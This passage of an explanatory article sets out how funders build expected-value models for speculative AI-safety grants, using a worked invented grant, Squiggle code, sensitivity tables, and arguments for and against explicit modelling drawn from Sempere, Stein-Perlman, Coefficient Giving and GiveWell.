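# Expected-value models for individual speculative grants

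## What a grant model contains and how it is calculated

An expected-value model of a grant estimates how much good the grant will do on average, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Funders usually calculate this by multiplying the chance that the project works, the size of the benefit if it does, and the share of that benefit that would not have happened anyway. They make such calculations for health and animal-welfare programmes, and some also make them for grants meant to reduce existential risk from artificial intelligence, which is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. For these AI grants, most of the inputs are guesses, and funders disagree about how much weight to give the result.

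This method is informally called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It produces a rough answer by multiplying a few guessed quantities. *Fermi estimate*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, describes the aim as getting within about a factor of ten of the truth. Many funders call their own versions back-of-the-envelope calculations, or BOTECs.

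### Speculative grants

A speculative grant will probably achieve little, but a funder makes it because a success could matter a great deal. EA Funds, a group of pooled philanthropic funds, launched its Transformative AI Fund in August 2026 to make grants of this kind to early-stage projects, typically for less than $150,000. The fund's managers expect most of the grants to return little or nothing, and the occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. The fund it replaced, the Long-Term Future Fund, had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. For a grant of that size, a few weeks of a specialist's time spent on a model would cost a noticeable fraction of the grant, so any model has to be quick to build.

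A funder of medical research can eventually find out whether its guesses were right. *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025), from Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, describes a grant for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an added treatment for tuberculosis. About 6% of patients treated for tuberculosis die, and staff guessed that the drug might cut that death rate by a tenth. Researchers can check this guess by counting deaths in later trials.

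Nobody can do the same for existential risk. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so estimates rely on theoretical arguments and expert judgment (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). There is also no second world to use as a control. Suppose the background risk were 10% and a research project lowered it by 40 in a million. A trial meeting the usual statistical standards would need close to 900 million copies of the world in each arm to detect the difference.

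Some of the chain can still be checked. Jeff Kaufman, in a 2023 comment on the forum post *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, granted that averting extinction gives no usable feedback but pointed out that a funder can check a project's earlier steps, such as whether the research got done, whether it worked and whether anyone adopted it. Only the last link, from a technique in use to a lower probability of catastrophe, can't be measured. The funder still has to decide on the application. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that risk management in general has no alternative to working with imprecise and contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

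### The basic formula

Most models of a single research grant are some version of this:

**value per dollar = chance of success × chance of adoption × risk removed if adopted × counterfactual share ÷ cost**

The chance of success is the probability that the project produces what it set out to. The chance of adoption is the probability that the people who build or govern AI systems use the result, given that the project succeeded. Using the overall chance of adoption here would count the chance of failure twice. Risk removed is the amount by which adoption lowers the probability of existential catastrophe. The counterfactual share is the fraction of the result that would not have happened without the grant. It is included because another funder might have paid for the work or another team might have found the same thing.

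A single grant changes risk by a tiny amount, so models measure the change in small units. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points, or 100 microdooms. Funders usually invert the formula and use dollars per basis point, where a lower figure is better.

One of Open Philanthropy's published examples, from its work on lead poisoning, has the same structure. The grant paid for tests of a handheld X-ray device that detects lead in paint. Staff gave it a 50% chance of becoming a published reference method, and assumed that countries with 20% of the lead burden in poorer countries would then adopt it. Paint accounts for perhaps 5% of that burden, and they estimated that using the device would remove 32% of the paint problem in countries that adopted it. Multiplying these figures gives 0.16% of the total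 burden. They then gave the method's development 10% of the credit for its results, gave their own grant 80% of that share, and assumed the money brought the method forward by eight years. With a project cost of about $350,000, the estimated return was roughly 6,500 to one, in the funder's own unit of social value. Its funding bar, the lowest estimated value per dollar at which it will make a grant, was slightly over 2,000 to one.

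Several of those inputs are as speculative as anything in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy describes the credit and speed-up assumptions as speculative. But staff could calculate the benefit using 117 million babies and a figure for the lead in their blood, while there is no comparable data for the matching term in an AI model, the risk removed if adopted.

### A worked example

A hypothetical $100,000 grant funds one year of AI safety research. The project has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, AI developers have a 25% chance of adopting the resulting technique. Adoption would remove 40 microdooms of risk, and the counterfactual share is 30%.

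The chance that the project both succeeds and finds users is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. Multiplying 40 microdooms by 5% gives 2 microdooms, and 30% of that is 0.6 microdooms, the expected effect of the grant. The grant is $100,000, so one microdoom costs about $167,000 and a basis point about $16.7 million.

Suppose the funder's bar is $25 million per basis point. This figure is invented, like the grant, though some people in the field have published real ones. The grant needs an expected effect of 0.4 microdooms to meet this bar. It passes, and any one of the four inputs could fall by a third before that changed.

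The calculated outcome, 0.6, will almost certainly never occur. In 95 cases out of 100, the project fails or nobody adopts it, so it removes no risk. The 0.6 is an average of those zeros and a few large effects.

### Replacing a number with a range

The estimate that adoption would remove 40 microdooms is uncertain, and a more candid modeller might say that the number is probably between 1.5 and 150. Modellers usually write such a guess as a 90% interval, a range with a 5% chance that the true value lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above. They also have to choose how the probability is spread across the range, and for quantities that could be off by a factor of ten either way, they commonly use a lognormal distribution.

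A lognormal is a bell curve drawn on a scale of ratios, so being ten times the middle is as likely as being a tenth of it, just as being 10 above the middle of an ordinary bell curve is as likely as being 10 below. It suits quantities that cannot be negative and that result from multiplying many factors. The modelling tool Guesstimate gives this use in its list of *Distributions*.

Measured by ratios, the midpoint of the range 1.5 to 150 is 15, because 150 is ten times 15 and 1.5 is a tenth of it. This midpoint is the median, so the true figure is as likely to be above 15 as below it. The mean is considerably higher, because high values raise it much more than low values lower it. The top of the range is 135 above the median, while the bottom is only 13.5 below.

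The gap between the median and the mean follows from the width of the range. Analytica's *Log-normal distribution*, a page from the manual of a commercial modelling program, explains that a median and a 95th percentile fully determine a lognormal distribution. Here the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, usually written σ, is ln(150/15) ÷ 1.645, or 1.40. The mean of a lognormal equals the median times e^(σ²/2). That factor is 2.66, so the mean is 15 × 2.66, or about 40.

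The candid modeller and the one who simply wrote "40" therefore get the same expected value, which works out to $16.7 million per basis point. But a modeller who chose the most reasonable single guess from the middle of the range would have written 15. The expected effect would be 0.225 microdooms and the cost about $44 million per basis point, well above the bar. The same beliefs about the project lead to a grant or a rejection depending on which summary of the range the modeller puts into the formula.

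Expected value depends on the mean reduction in risk, because the mean determines the total that many such grants would remove. If a funder made 1,000 grants exactly like this one, for $100 million in all, about 50 would end in adoption. If each of those removed the median 15 microdooms, the total would be 750. But some would remove 2 and one or two might remove 300, and the total would average 2,000. A funder who wants to remove the most risk for its money should care about that total. The median outcome of the whole grant, failures included, is zero, so a funder who judged by the median would never make a speculative grant.

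In this example, the true figure has only a 24% chance of reaching the mean of 40 microdooms and about a 34% chance of clearing the bar of roughly 27. The top 5% of the distribution, above 150 microdooms, contributes about 40% of the mean. A funder who relies on the $16.7 million figure is therefore relying heavily on outcomes that its own modeller considers unlikely. Even across 1,000 grants, the total could easily miss 2,000 by a third or more in either direction, because it would depend so much on a handful of the 50.

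### Guesstimate and Squiggle

A pocket calculator is enough for a model with one uncertain input, but modellers use simulation when there are several, each with its own probability distribution. A Monte Carlo model repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing every input at random from its distribution, and collects the results into a single output distribution.

Guesstimate does this in a spreadsheet. A user types a range such as "1.5 to 150" into a cell, as the tool's *Introduction* explains, and links cells with ordinary formulas. Each uncertain cell holds 5,000 random samples. To multiply two cells, according to Guesstimate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program multiplies the first sample in one cell by the first in the other, the second by the second, and so on. The 5,000 products become the new cell's samples.

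Squiggle is a small programming language for the same job, from the same organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). Its makers, in *Announcing Squiggle Early Access*, recommended it over Guesstimate for larger models and because people can track changes to plain text. They also reported that the Future Fund, a grantmaker, had begun trying it out for valuing grants. The invented grant takes seven lines:

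```
cost = 100k
success = 0.2
adoption = 0.25
riskRemoved = 1.5 to 150     // microdooms, 90% interval
counterfactual = 0.3
microdooms = success * adoption * riskRemoved * counterfactual
100 * cost / mean(microdooms)     // dollars per basis point
```

According to the Squiggle function reference, "to" creates a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval between the two numbers, and `mean()` returns the expected value. The last line comes to about $16.7 million. Replacing `mean(microdooms)` with the median, `quantile(microdooms, 0.5)`, raises the result to about $44 million.

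That last line has to average before dividing, because the funder wants total cost over total effect. If the modeller divides first, writing `mean(100 * cost / microdooms)`, the answer rises to about $118 million per basis point. Draws in which the project removes almost no risk have an enormous cost per basis point and dominate the average. A wide lognormal for the chance of adoption can also cause errors, since it will occasionally produce a probability above 100%. A beta distribution, which Guesstimate lists for proportions, avoids this.

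Both tools record the user's guesses. Squiggle's *Overview* describes the language as meant for intuitive estimation, with no support for Bayesian inference, so the user has to revise a range when new evidence arrives. Gooen (2026), the founder of QURI, announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub, the site that hosts Squiggle models, would keep running, with no major changes and no full-time staff. Drafting a model has become easier. When QURI held its *$300 Fermi Model Competition* in early 2025, it observed that people could already get such estimates by chatting with most language models, but that few had taken much advantage of this.

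### Finding the input that matters most

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when an input changes. The simplest kind changes one input at a time. In the table, each of the invented grant's three probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and risk removed keeps its range of 1.5 to 150. The starting estimate is $16.7 million per basis point, and the bar is $25 million.

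| Input | Low and high values | Cost per basis point at the low value | Cost per basis point at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% to 40% | $33 million | $8 million |
| Chance of adoption | 12.5% to 50% | $33 million | $8 million |
| Counterfactual share | 15% to 60% | $33 million | $8 million |
| Risk removed if adopted | 1.5 to 150 microdooms | $444 million | $4 million |

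When a formula only multiplies its inputs, halving any one of them halves the result. The inputs differ in how uncertain they are. Estimates of risk removed span a factor of 100, while the others span a factor of four, so risk removed accounts for nearly four-fifths of the spread in the result on a logarithmic scale.

For the same question in larger models, Guesstimate has an *Analysis Mode* that plots the samples of each input against the samples of the output. The tool's guide recommends first refining the input with the highest correlation. This advice works less well here than in the guide's example, which estimates the number of piano tuners in Boston. Anyone can look up how many people own pianos, but no experiment can pin down the input that dominates the spread here. An afternoon spent asking AI developers whether they would use the technique may improve the estimate more than a month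 spent refining the microdooms figure.

Changing one input at a time can also make a model's result look more robust than it is. Open Philanthropy reported that its lead-paint grant stayed above the bar when staff moved any one input to the pessimistic end of its range. Moving adoption from 20% to its pessimistic value of 10% halves the result, as does moving credit from 10% to its pessimistic value of 5%. Making both changes cuts the result to about 1,600 to one, which is below the bar.

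### Errors that simulation cannot repair

Drawing more samples reduces only the random sampling error. With 5,000 draws, the mean for the invented grant varies by about 3.5% from run to run, and with a million it would barely vary. The larger errors come from the modeller's inputs and assumptions. In *Quality assurance for Monte Carlo risk assessment* (1995), the risk analyst Scott Ferson wrote that analysts commonly ignore correlations between inputs, lack the data to support their distributions, and use questionable model structures. He added that most practitioners admitted these problems but rarely checked how much they affected the results.

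The formula includes only one route from grant to outcome, but real projects have several. Suppose that the technique, once adopted, has a one-in-ten chance of giving developers false confidence, so that they release a dangerous system and add 200 microdooms of risk. The expected benefit of adoption then falls from 40 microdooms to 20, and the cost rises to $33 million per basis point, which is too high for the grant to pass. A modeller who had not thought of this route would not discover it by drawing more samples. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, traces this difficulty to the foundations of probability, because a probability can be assigned only to an event that someone can describe, and nobody has yet imagined many of the possible harms from AI.

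*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) raises a more general form of the worry, using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as its test case. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so it is suspect when the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the probability itself. An effect of 0.6 in a million is small enough for this to apply. How much it matters depends on what the grant does if the model is wrong. If the grant does nothing, a 10% chance of a flaw lowers the estimate by 10%, which hardly matters beside a hundredfold range, but if it can do harm, the possibility of a flaw may matter more than everything in the model.

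**Inputs wrongly treated as independent.** By default, simulation tools draw each input independently. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (1996), Ferson multiplied two quantities with well-specified lognormal distributions and medians of 2 and 5. A standard simulation put the chance of the product exceeding 14 at 6.5%. With nothing known about how the two quantities were related, the true frequency could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

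Dependence between inputs can change the mean of their product as well as its tails. In the invented grant, suppose there are two equally likely kinds of success. A cheap, minor technique would remove 10 microdooms, and developers would adopt it 45% of the time. A costly, powerful one would remove 70, and they would adopt it 5% of the time. The averages are still 25% and 40 microdooms, but the grant now costs about $42 million per basis point, because developers usually reject the technique that would help more. If the two adoption rates were swapped, the averages would stay the same but the cost would be about $10 million per basis point, so a model that uses only the averages cannot distinguish the two cases.

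A simulation's output is unreliable if its input ranges are too narrow. Language models now draft many such estimates, and some of the clearest recent measurements of overconfidence come from testing them. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) put Fermi questions to several small commercial models and asked for 99% intervals. The intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time, and asking for more confidence barely widened them. The models are now old and the questions came from school science competitions, so the exact figure will not carry over to today's systems or to grants, but the overconfidence probably will. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and reports that on average they are too sure they are right, "like people".

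Widening the range is the obvious remedy, but it also raises the grant's estimated value. If the modeller keeps the median at 15 microdooms but widens the interval to 0.5–450, the mean rises from 40 to about 127 and the cost drops to roughly $5 million per basis point. The grant now looks three times better because the modeller is less certain. The usual correction for this error is shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate back towards what the modeller believed before making it, and moves it further the noisier it is. Neither Guesstimate nor Squiggle applies shrinkage automatically.

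People who fund work on AI risk agree on these weaknesses but disagree about how much a model's estimate should influence a grant decision. Some think funders should model each grant explicitly and base most of the decision on the estimate. Others use models as one input alongside judgement. Still others think experienced grantmakers should rely on their own judgement of people and projects, with little or no formal modelling.

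## The case for modelling grants explicitly

Supporters of explicit modelling want a funder to write down an estimate for each speculative grant and, in most cases, to follow it. This requires more than careful thought. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses the purchase of a printer to distinguish "quantified" decisions from merely "rational" ones. A quantified buyer commits to one measure for all the options, such as net dollars gained, and uses it to estimate each printer's value, including the convenience of printing at home. For grants against existential risk, the measure would be microdooms or something equivalent.

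Few people hold this view in full. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, developed much of the argument at Gooen's organisation, QURI. Michael Dickens, an independent donor, built a model with a prior to guide his own giving. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) calls his approach "BOTEC maximalism". He puts numbers on things whenever he can, relies on them heavily, and knows of nobody outside his team who does the same.

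Some donors would welcome such numbers. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone had published even rough estimates for AI safety charities. His example of a useful answer was that $10 million to some organisation would reduce extinction risk from AI by 0.01–0.1%, or $1 million to $10 million per basis point.

### The number behind every decision

Approving or rejecting a grant implies a judgement about its value, even if nobody writes that judgement down. Approving the invented grant commits its funder to an expected effect of at least 0.4 microdooms, the amount needed to meet the bar. If the grantmaker also accepts the model's three probabilities, approval makes sense only if adoption would remove at least about 27 microdooms. A grantmaker who approves the grant is relying on that being true, even if they think nobody could estimate the quantity.

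The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar argument about science funding. Reviewers often judge a proposal's risk and its potential value separately and in words, so nobody states how much extra risk a higher potential value would justify. The federation suggests asking reviewers to predict the probability and value of each possible outcome.

A single decision gives only a lower or upper limit of 27, and only if the funder applies its bar consistently. Suppose the same funder rejects a $50,000 project that its staff consider just as useful as the invented grant. Approving the grant implies an effect of at least 0.4 microdooms, while rejecting the project implies one below 0.2. One of the decisions must be wrong by the funder's own standard, but staff would probably not notice if they had written down neither figure.

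### Why supporters reject scoring rubrics

Suppose a grantmaker moves $1 million from a project at the bar to one ten times as good. By Stein-Perlman's arithmetic, this adds as much value as another $9 million spent at the bar. Moving the money to a project 1.5 times as good adds only $500,000 by the same measure. On this view, a grantmaker does the most good by finding the rare outstanding project, and needs a scale that distinguishes it from projects only slightly above the bar.

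Many evaluators instead use a rubric, which is a checklist or set of ratings that they add up. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, objects that a project with twice the score is not necessarily twice as valuable. It may even be the worse project if the rubric gives too little weight to what matters most. The table scores the invented grant and a rival at the same price on a simple rubric, with one to five points per row.

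| | Invented grant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% (3 points) | 60% (4 points) |
| Chance of adoption | 25% (3 points) | 50% (4 points) |
| Counterfactual share | 30% (3 points) | 60% (4 points) |
| Risk removed if adopted | 40 microdooms (3 points) | 0.4 microdooms (1 point) |
| **Rubric total** | **12 points** | **13 points** |
| **Expected effect** | **0.6 microdooms** | **0.072 microdooms** |

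The rival project scores higher on the rubric because it is safer, and it can lose only two points for a benefit that would be a hundred times smaller if it succeeded. Its expected benefit is about an eighth as large.

A funder could fix the rubric by making each extra point represent a tripling of the underlying quantity. The scores would then be logarithmic, so adding them would be equivalent to multiplying the quantities, and the rubric would become a rough expected-value model. But a scale from 1 to 5 would still cover only a factor of 81, less than the range of plausible values for risk removed.

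All this assumes that grants really differ by such large factors. Stein-Perlman warns that many of his observations are a priori, and nobody can measure how much AI safety grants differ in the risk they remove. Estimates that differ by a factor of 100 don't prove that the grants do, since estimates for two equally good grants could differ that much through error alone.

### Disagreement, checking and reuse

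Two grantmakers who disagree about whether a project is "promising" may never find out why, but if both have written models, they can compare them input by input. Sempere's 2026 piece, written some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive, includes SoGive's objections to one of his models. The model estimates how much AI safety research has cost per basis point of existential risk removed. Sempere assumed that the field had reduced this risk by 0.01% to 2%, and that it employed 300 to 10,000 people for three to seven years each, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. SoGive suspected that the risk reduction and the cost per person were higher, and that the field was smaller and the careers were shorter.

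Three of SoGive's four changes would make the research look cheaper, while the fourth, a higher cost per person, would make it look more expensive. The ranges also suggest which inputs are most worth discussing. Sempere's estimate of risk reduction spans a factor of 200, but his estimate of annual cost spans a factor of only about two, so an argument about salaries would hardly matter.

A funder can also check written probabilities later. The Federation of American Scientists points out that scoring reviewers' forecasts would show how accurate they are and whether they tend to be too high or too low. If a grantmaker gives 50 projects a 20% chance of success each, about ten should succeed. If only three do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because three or fewer successes would occur less than 1% of the time if the projects were independent and the estimates were right. A funder can't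 run this test if the grantmaker only called all 50 projects promising. However, the test covers only the early steps of the chain and doesn't check the estimate of risk removed.

Nuño Sempere has used numbers to criticise Open Philanthropy's grants to criminal justice reform, which totalled $200 million between 2013 and 2021. He estimates that they did distinctly less good than its grants in global health and development. He is "fairly sure" that the funder could have seen sooner that the area was unpromising, though it is easier to be sure of this in hindsight.

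Models also take less work to build when funders reuse their estimates. Once a funder has estimated how often AI developers adopt outside research, its staff can use the same figure for the next application and spend their time on what is new about the project. Gooen is working on tools that could help with this. The Foresight Institute's page *Ozzie Gooen* lists a 2026 project on using language models to evaluate documents about strategy and priorities. It also lists LongtermWiki, a knowledge base covering the field's organisations, debates and track records.

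### Sempere's ten methods

Sempere's 2026 piece compares ten ways of deciding how much a funder should pay to reduce existential risk. The last two columns give his verdicts.

| Method | What it involves | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Comparing worlds with and without the project | Impossible | No |
| Shapley values | Dividing credit among everyone who contributed | Even more impossible | No |
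| Natural experiments | Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off | Unlikely | No |
| Direct estimate of risk reduction | Estimating each step from project to lower risk | With effort | Maybe |
| Relative value comparison | Asking people how much better one project is than another | Yes | Maybe |
| Intermediate outputs | Counting research papers, mentoring and so on, adjusted for quality | Yes | Yes |
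| Sanity checks or thresholds | Looking for facts that settle the decision at once | Yes | Yes |
| Other funders as a benchmark | Comparing a grant with what another fund achieves | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Trusting an experienced grantmaker | Yes | In moderation |
| Impact rubric | Adding up scores | Yes | No |

Shapley values, a concept from game theory, give each contributor the average of what that person adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined. Calculating them would require outcomes from even more alternative worlds than a randomised trial would. As a crude substitute, Sempere suggests lowering an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps the result depends on. Natural experiments are more realistic for fellowships, where a funder could follow applicants who were narrowly accepted or rejected, but most projects offer too few cases.

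The basic formula directly estimates risk reduction, a method Sempere rates only "maybe". He likes that it would put very different projects on the same scale, but warns that the modeller may fail to convince anyone else, and may end up with numbers that "you yourself might not trust".

His two clear recommendations are more modest. He suggests estimating intermediate outputs and asking blunt questions, such as whether the organisation is doing anything at all, whether some other project is better in every respect, and whether the cost is absurdly high or low. For the last question, he calculates dollar thresholds above and below which the decision should be easy.

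Neither method fully avoids the harder estimate. Sempere concedes that a funder choosing between different kinds of output, such as ten good papers and a year of mentoring, still needs relative values or a direct estimate of risk. To use a threshold in dollars per basis point, a funder must first guess the grant's effect in basis points, though a very rough guess will do if the grant is far from the threshold.

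Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, already compares funding opportunities with each other because their absolute long-term impact is so hard to estimate. *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes its method, which is based on the chess rating system that turns the results of many head-to-head contests into a single scale. Sempere thinks comparisons of this general kind capture people's intuitions about value but take a lot of time and can be opaque.

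Funders most often rely on expert intuition and an unwritten bar. Sempere accepts that this could work if the experts have good judgement. He allows for it "in moderation", partly because he thinks too little estimation work exists for funders to stop depending on individuals soon. He is less keen on benchmarking against other funders, because two funders may each hold back hoping the other will pay, or may defer to each other.

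When Sempere finally published the piece, he added that he could probably not produce it today. He had lost the "youthful innocence" to think it worth the effort, given the idiosyncrasies of funding institutions. This complaint about funders has no bearing on whether the estimates are accurate, but it counts against the practical case for modelling, because even an accurate estimate does no good if no funder acts on it.

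### Are guessed inputs worthless?

The obvious objection is that multiplying guesses produces another guess that looks like a measurement. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that the data needed to correct speculative estimates do not exist. Nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most philanthropic programmes, and new causes are too recent for anyone to have done so.

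Supporters reply that a grantmaker who refuses to write down a number is guessing too. In a well-known version of this reply, *If It’s Worth Doing, It’s Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (Alexander, 2013) argues that a doctor interpreting a breast-cancer test will often do better with invented figures than with a gut feeling, provided the figures are right to within a factor of ten.

In the textbook version of this problem, 1% of the women tested have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm to 9.6% of healthy women, so a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer. Doctors who judge this by instinct have often said about 75%. A doctor who had to guess all three figures might choose 3%, 90% and 5%. Each of those errors pushes her answer up, but she still gets 36%, about half the instinctive answer.

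Her invented figures help because the calculation includes how rare the disease is, which people tend to ignore when they rely on instinct. A grantmaker excited about a clever technique could just as easily forget that developers might not use it, or that someone else might have paid for it. In the invented grant, the three probabilities multiply to 1.5%, and leaving out two of them would make the grant look more than ten times better.

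Sometimes the worst guess also cancels out when a funder compares two projects. If both aim at the same technique and one is twice as likely to succeed, it is twice as good whether adoption would remove 40 microdooms or 4. This helps the funder rank similar projects, but not decide whether either one meets the bar or choose between a technical project and a political campaign.

The reply is weakest on the estimate of microdooms. Alexander's condition allowed an error of up to a factor of ten, and the modeller's 90% interval of 1.5 to 150 extends exactly a factor of ten either side of its median. People tend to make such intervals too narrow, so the chance of an error larger than that is probably well above 10%.

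Unaided judgement also probably does not rest on the same guesses. A grantmaker who knows an applicant's work may have a good sense of the whole project without being able to put a probability on any one step. Splitting a judgement into parts helps only if the parts are easier to guess than the whole. Suppose a modeller is typically off by a factor of three on each of four independent inputs. Some of the errors offset one another, but the product of the inputs will typically be off by a factor of nine. Sempere writes that multiplying many wide distributions often produces a narrower one. The product's range is narrower than if all the worst cases were combined, which would give an error of a factor of 81, but it is still wider than that of any single input. A grantmaker whose hunch about the whole project is usually within a factor of five would do better to trust it than the model.

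Some evidence from other fields suggests that even poor models can make better decisions than people. Pacific Standard's *Sometimes, Even Bad Models Make Better Decisions Than People* reports a study by Matthew Holden, who builds models for managing fisheries and invasive species. People making environmental management decisions typically chose worse than statistical models did, even when the models were wrong. But a funder of AI safety research can't check the last step of its model the way a fisheries manager can check a model against each season's catch.

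Stein-Perlman relies on such models more than almost anyone, but he advises most people against using them. He considers most people's calculations, including those of many mathematically minded people, "often terrible, much worse than mere intuition". He thinks the method works for his team because its members are good at quantifying the value of different goals and because a small team can talk through its disagreements. He offers no track record to support this, but if he is right, a funder that required every grantmaker to build a model might make worse decisions.

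Sempere (2021) ran into a more basic difficulty in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, where he tested how useful a quantified format would be by reviewing several groups that work to improve the long-term future. He produced no numerical estimates that could rank them, because he would first have had to quantify the remaining uncertainties about each group and convert its results to a common unit. He could list the questions such an estimate would have to answer, but he wrote that in the meantime funders would have to use "messier kinds of reasoning".

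## The case for using models as one input beside judgement

Funders who take the middle view build a model, compare its result with a funding bar, and consider what the model leaves out before they decide. Coefficient Giving has published the fullest account of this practice. Its guide covers grants in global health and wellbeing, but not its AI grants.

### How Coefficient Giving models a health grant

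Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives a simplified version of the formula that staff use:

**return = benefits per year × years of benefit × chance of success ÷ cost**

The years of benefit account for much of what the counterfactual share measures in the AI formula. Staff assume that most results would have happened eventually, so they count only the years by which a grant brings a result forward, or the years before a temporary benefit fades. To estimate the chance of success, they start from a base rate if they have one, such as the 50% chance that a Phase 1 drug trial leads to Phase 2, and adjust it for the project.

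To compare benefits to health and income, the funder measures both in a unit worth as much as one extra dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. Staff assume that the same percentage rise in income is equally valuable to everyone, so an extra dollar for someone living on $500 a year counts about 100 times as much. On this scale, doubling anyone's income for a year is worth $50,000 × ln 2, or about $35,000. Most studies find that people would pay between six months' and ten years' income for another year of life. The funder chose a figure in between, three years of doubled income, which makes a year of healthy life worth roughly $100,000.

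The bar of slightly over 2,000 therefore means that each dollar should do as much good as giving about $2,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year. For a health grant, this means adding one year of healthy life for just under $50.

Open Philanthropy's staff often calculate a grant's return several times, with optimistic and pessimistic inputs, but rarely run a Monte Carlo simulation. The funder says a key purpose of the exercise is to work out "what would have to be true" for the grant to reach the bar. For every large grant, staff still settle on a single best guess, which lets the funder track its impact and compare its programmes. They also consider things that are hard to model, such as the quality of an organisation's leadership and how much the funder would learn from the grant.

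### The tuberculosis trial

The estimate for the atorvastatin trial shows how a complete calculation works. Open Philanthropy staff expected 5.5 million people to be on treatment for drug-susceptible tuberculosis eight years after the grant, when the last trial would finish. They guessed that 60% of these patients, or 3.3 million, would take atorvastatin if it worked. Lowering their death rate from 6% to 5.4% would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year. Staff counted 27 years of healthy life for each death prevented, which made the annual benefit $54 billion in the funder's units.

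Staff assumed the grant would bring the treatment forward by one year, so $54 billion was also the total benefit. The trial cost $320,000, but they divided by $7 million, their rough estimate for all the remaining research and rollout, to avoid claiming credit for other people's spending. They gave the remaining trials a 40% chance of success. The return was $54 billion × 0.4 ÷ $7 million, or about 3,000. The grant would still have met the bar with a chance of success as low as 26%.

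More than a year later, staff listed three changes they would make in hindsight. They now thought the chance of success was closer to 30%, and that widespread adoption might take 18 years instead of eight, when there would be fewer patients to treat. But they also now believed that the grant brought the treatment forward by about three years, because the researcher had few other sources of money and they had supported him early. Staff reported only that the changes would raise the return overall. The table applies the three changes in turn to the original model, with cases still falling by 2% a year.

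| Change, added to those above it | Estimated return | Above the bar? |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | About 3,000 | Yes |
| Chance of success falls from 40% to 30% | About 2,300 | Yes |
| Adoption takes ten years longer | About 1,900 | No |
| Speed-up rises from one year to three | About 5,700 | Yes |

If staff had noticed only the first two errors, the corrected estimate would have been too low to justify the grant. The third correction raised the estimate to almost twice its original value. That correction is also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe when the treatment would have arrived without the grant.

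The invented AI grant clears its bar by about a half, the same margin as the original statin model, and small changes to its inputs can just as easily make it fail. Lowering its chance of success from 20% to 15% and its chance of adoption from 25% to 20% raises the cost from $16.7 million to $27.8 million per basis point, which is too expensive. A funder whose own inputs have changed this much has good reason to consider more than the model when an estimate is close to the bar.

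### Why GiveWell looks beyond its estimates

GiveWell has far better data than any funder of AI safety research, but it does not decide on cost-effectiveness alone either, and it advises readers not to take its cost-effectiveness estimates literally. In its early years it relied largely on published estimates from a reference work on disease control in developing countries. In 2011, according to GiveWell (2017), its staff investigated one of these estimates and found errors that made it wrong by a factor of about 100. GiveWell's own estimates can also change a great deal. On a page updated in September 2026, it reports that new research led it to raise its estimate for GiveDirectly's cash transfers to poor households to three to four times the previous figure.

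GiveWell researcher Adam Salisbury explained the organization's approach to critics who wanted it to model uncertainty more explicitly. Staff already mark down evidence they distrust, but may do so by the wrong amount. For example, they cut the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 87%, and cannot check that figure because nobody knows the true effect. A model may also omit an important benefit.

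Salisbury therefore prefers to spend extra time on perspectives outside the model. Staff ask whether experts they trust are excited about a programme, whether the case for it makes sense in words, and whether the people running it have a good track record. An expert's opinion may reflect problems or benefits that the modeller has not thought of. Salisbury and his colleagues also spoke to decision-makers in finance and philanthropy, none of whom would rely entirely on a quantitative model. This suggests the middle view is common among such decision-makers, but it is weak evidence that the view improves their decisions.

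Judgement can also expose mistakes in a model. GiveWell's figures implied that rotavirus caused only 2% of young children's diarrhoea deaths in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. If so, the rotavirus vaccine would prevent almost none of those deaths in Bihar. Yet a trial in India found that the vaccine reduced severe gastroenteritis by 54%, and Salisbury concluded that the assumption was probably bad.

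When a result seems strange, he advises finding the input behind it and reconsidering both that input and the intuition that made the result seem strange. This works best when staff can consult outside evidence, as they could for the vaccine but not for an estimate in microdooms. Staff may also examine only the results that surprise them, and so miss errors that favour a popular project.

### What Coefficient Giving has published about AI grants

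Coefficient Giving has published little about how it uses models for AI grants. Its clearest statement is from January 2023, when it was called Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky explained how it had raised its bar for longtermist grants, which aim to improve the long-run future and include its grants on AI risk.

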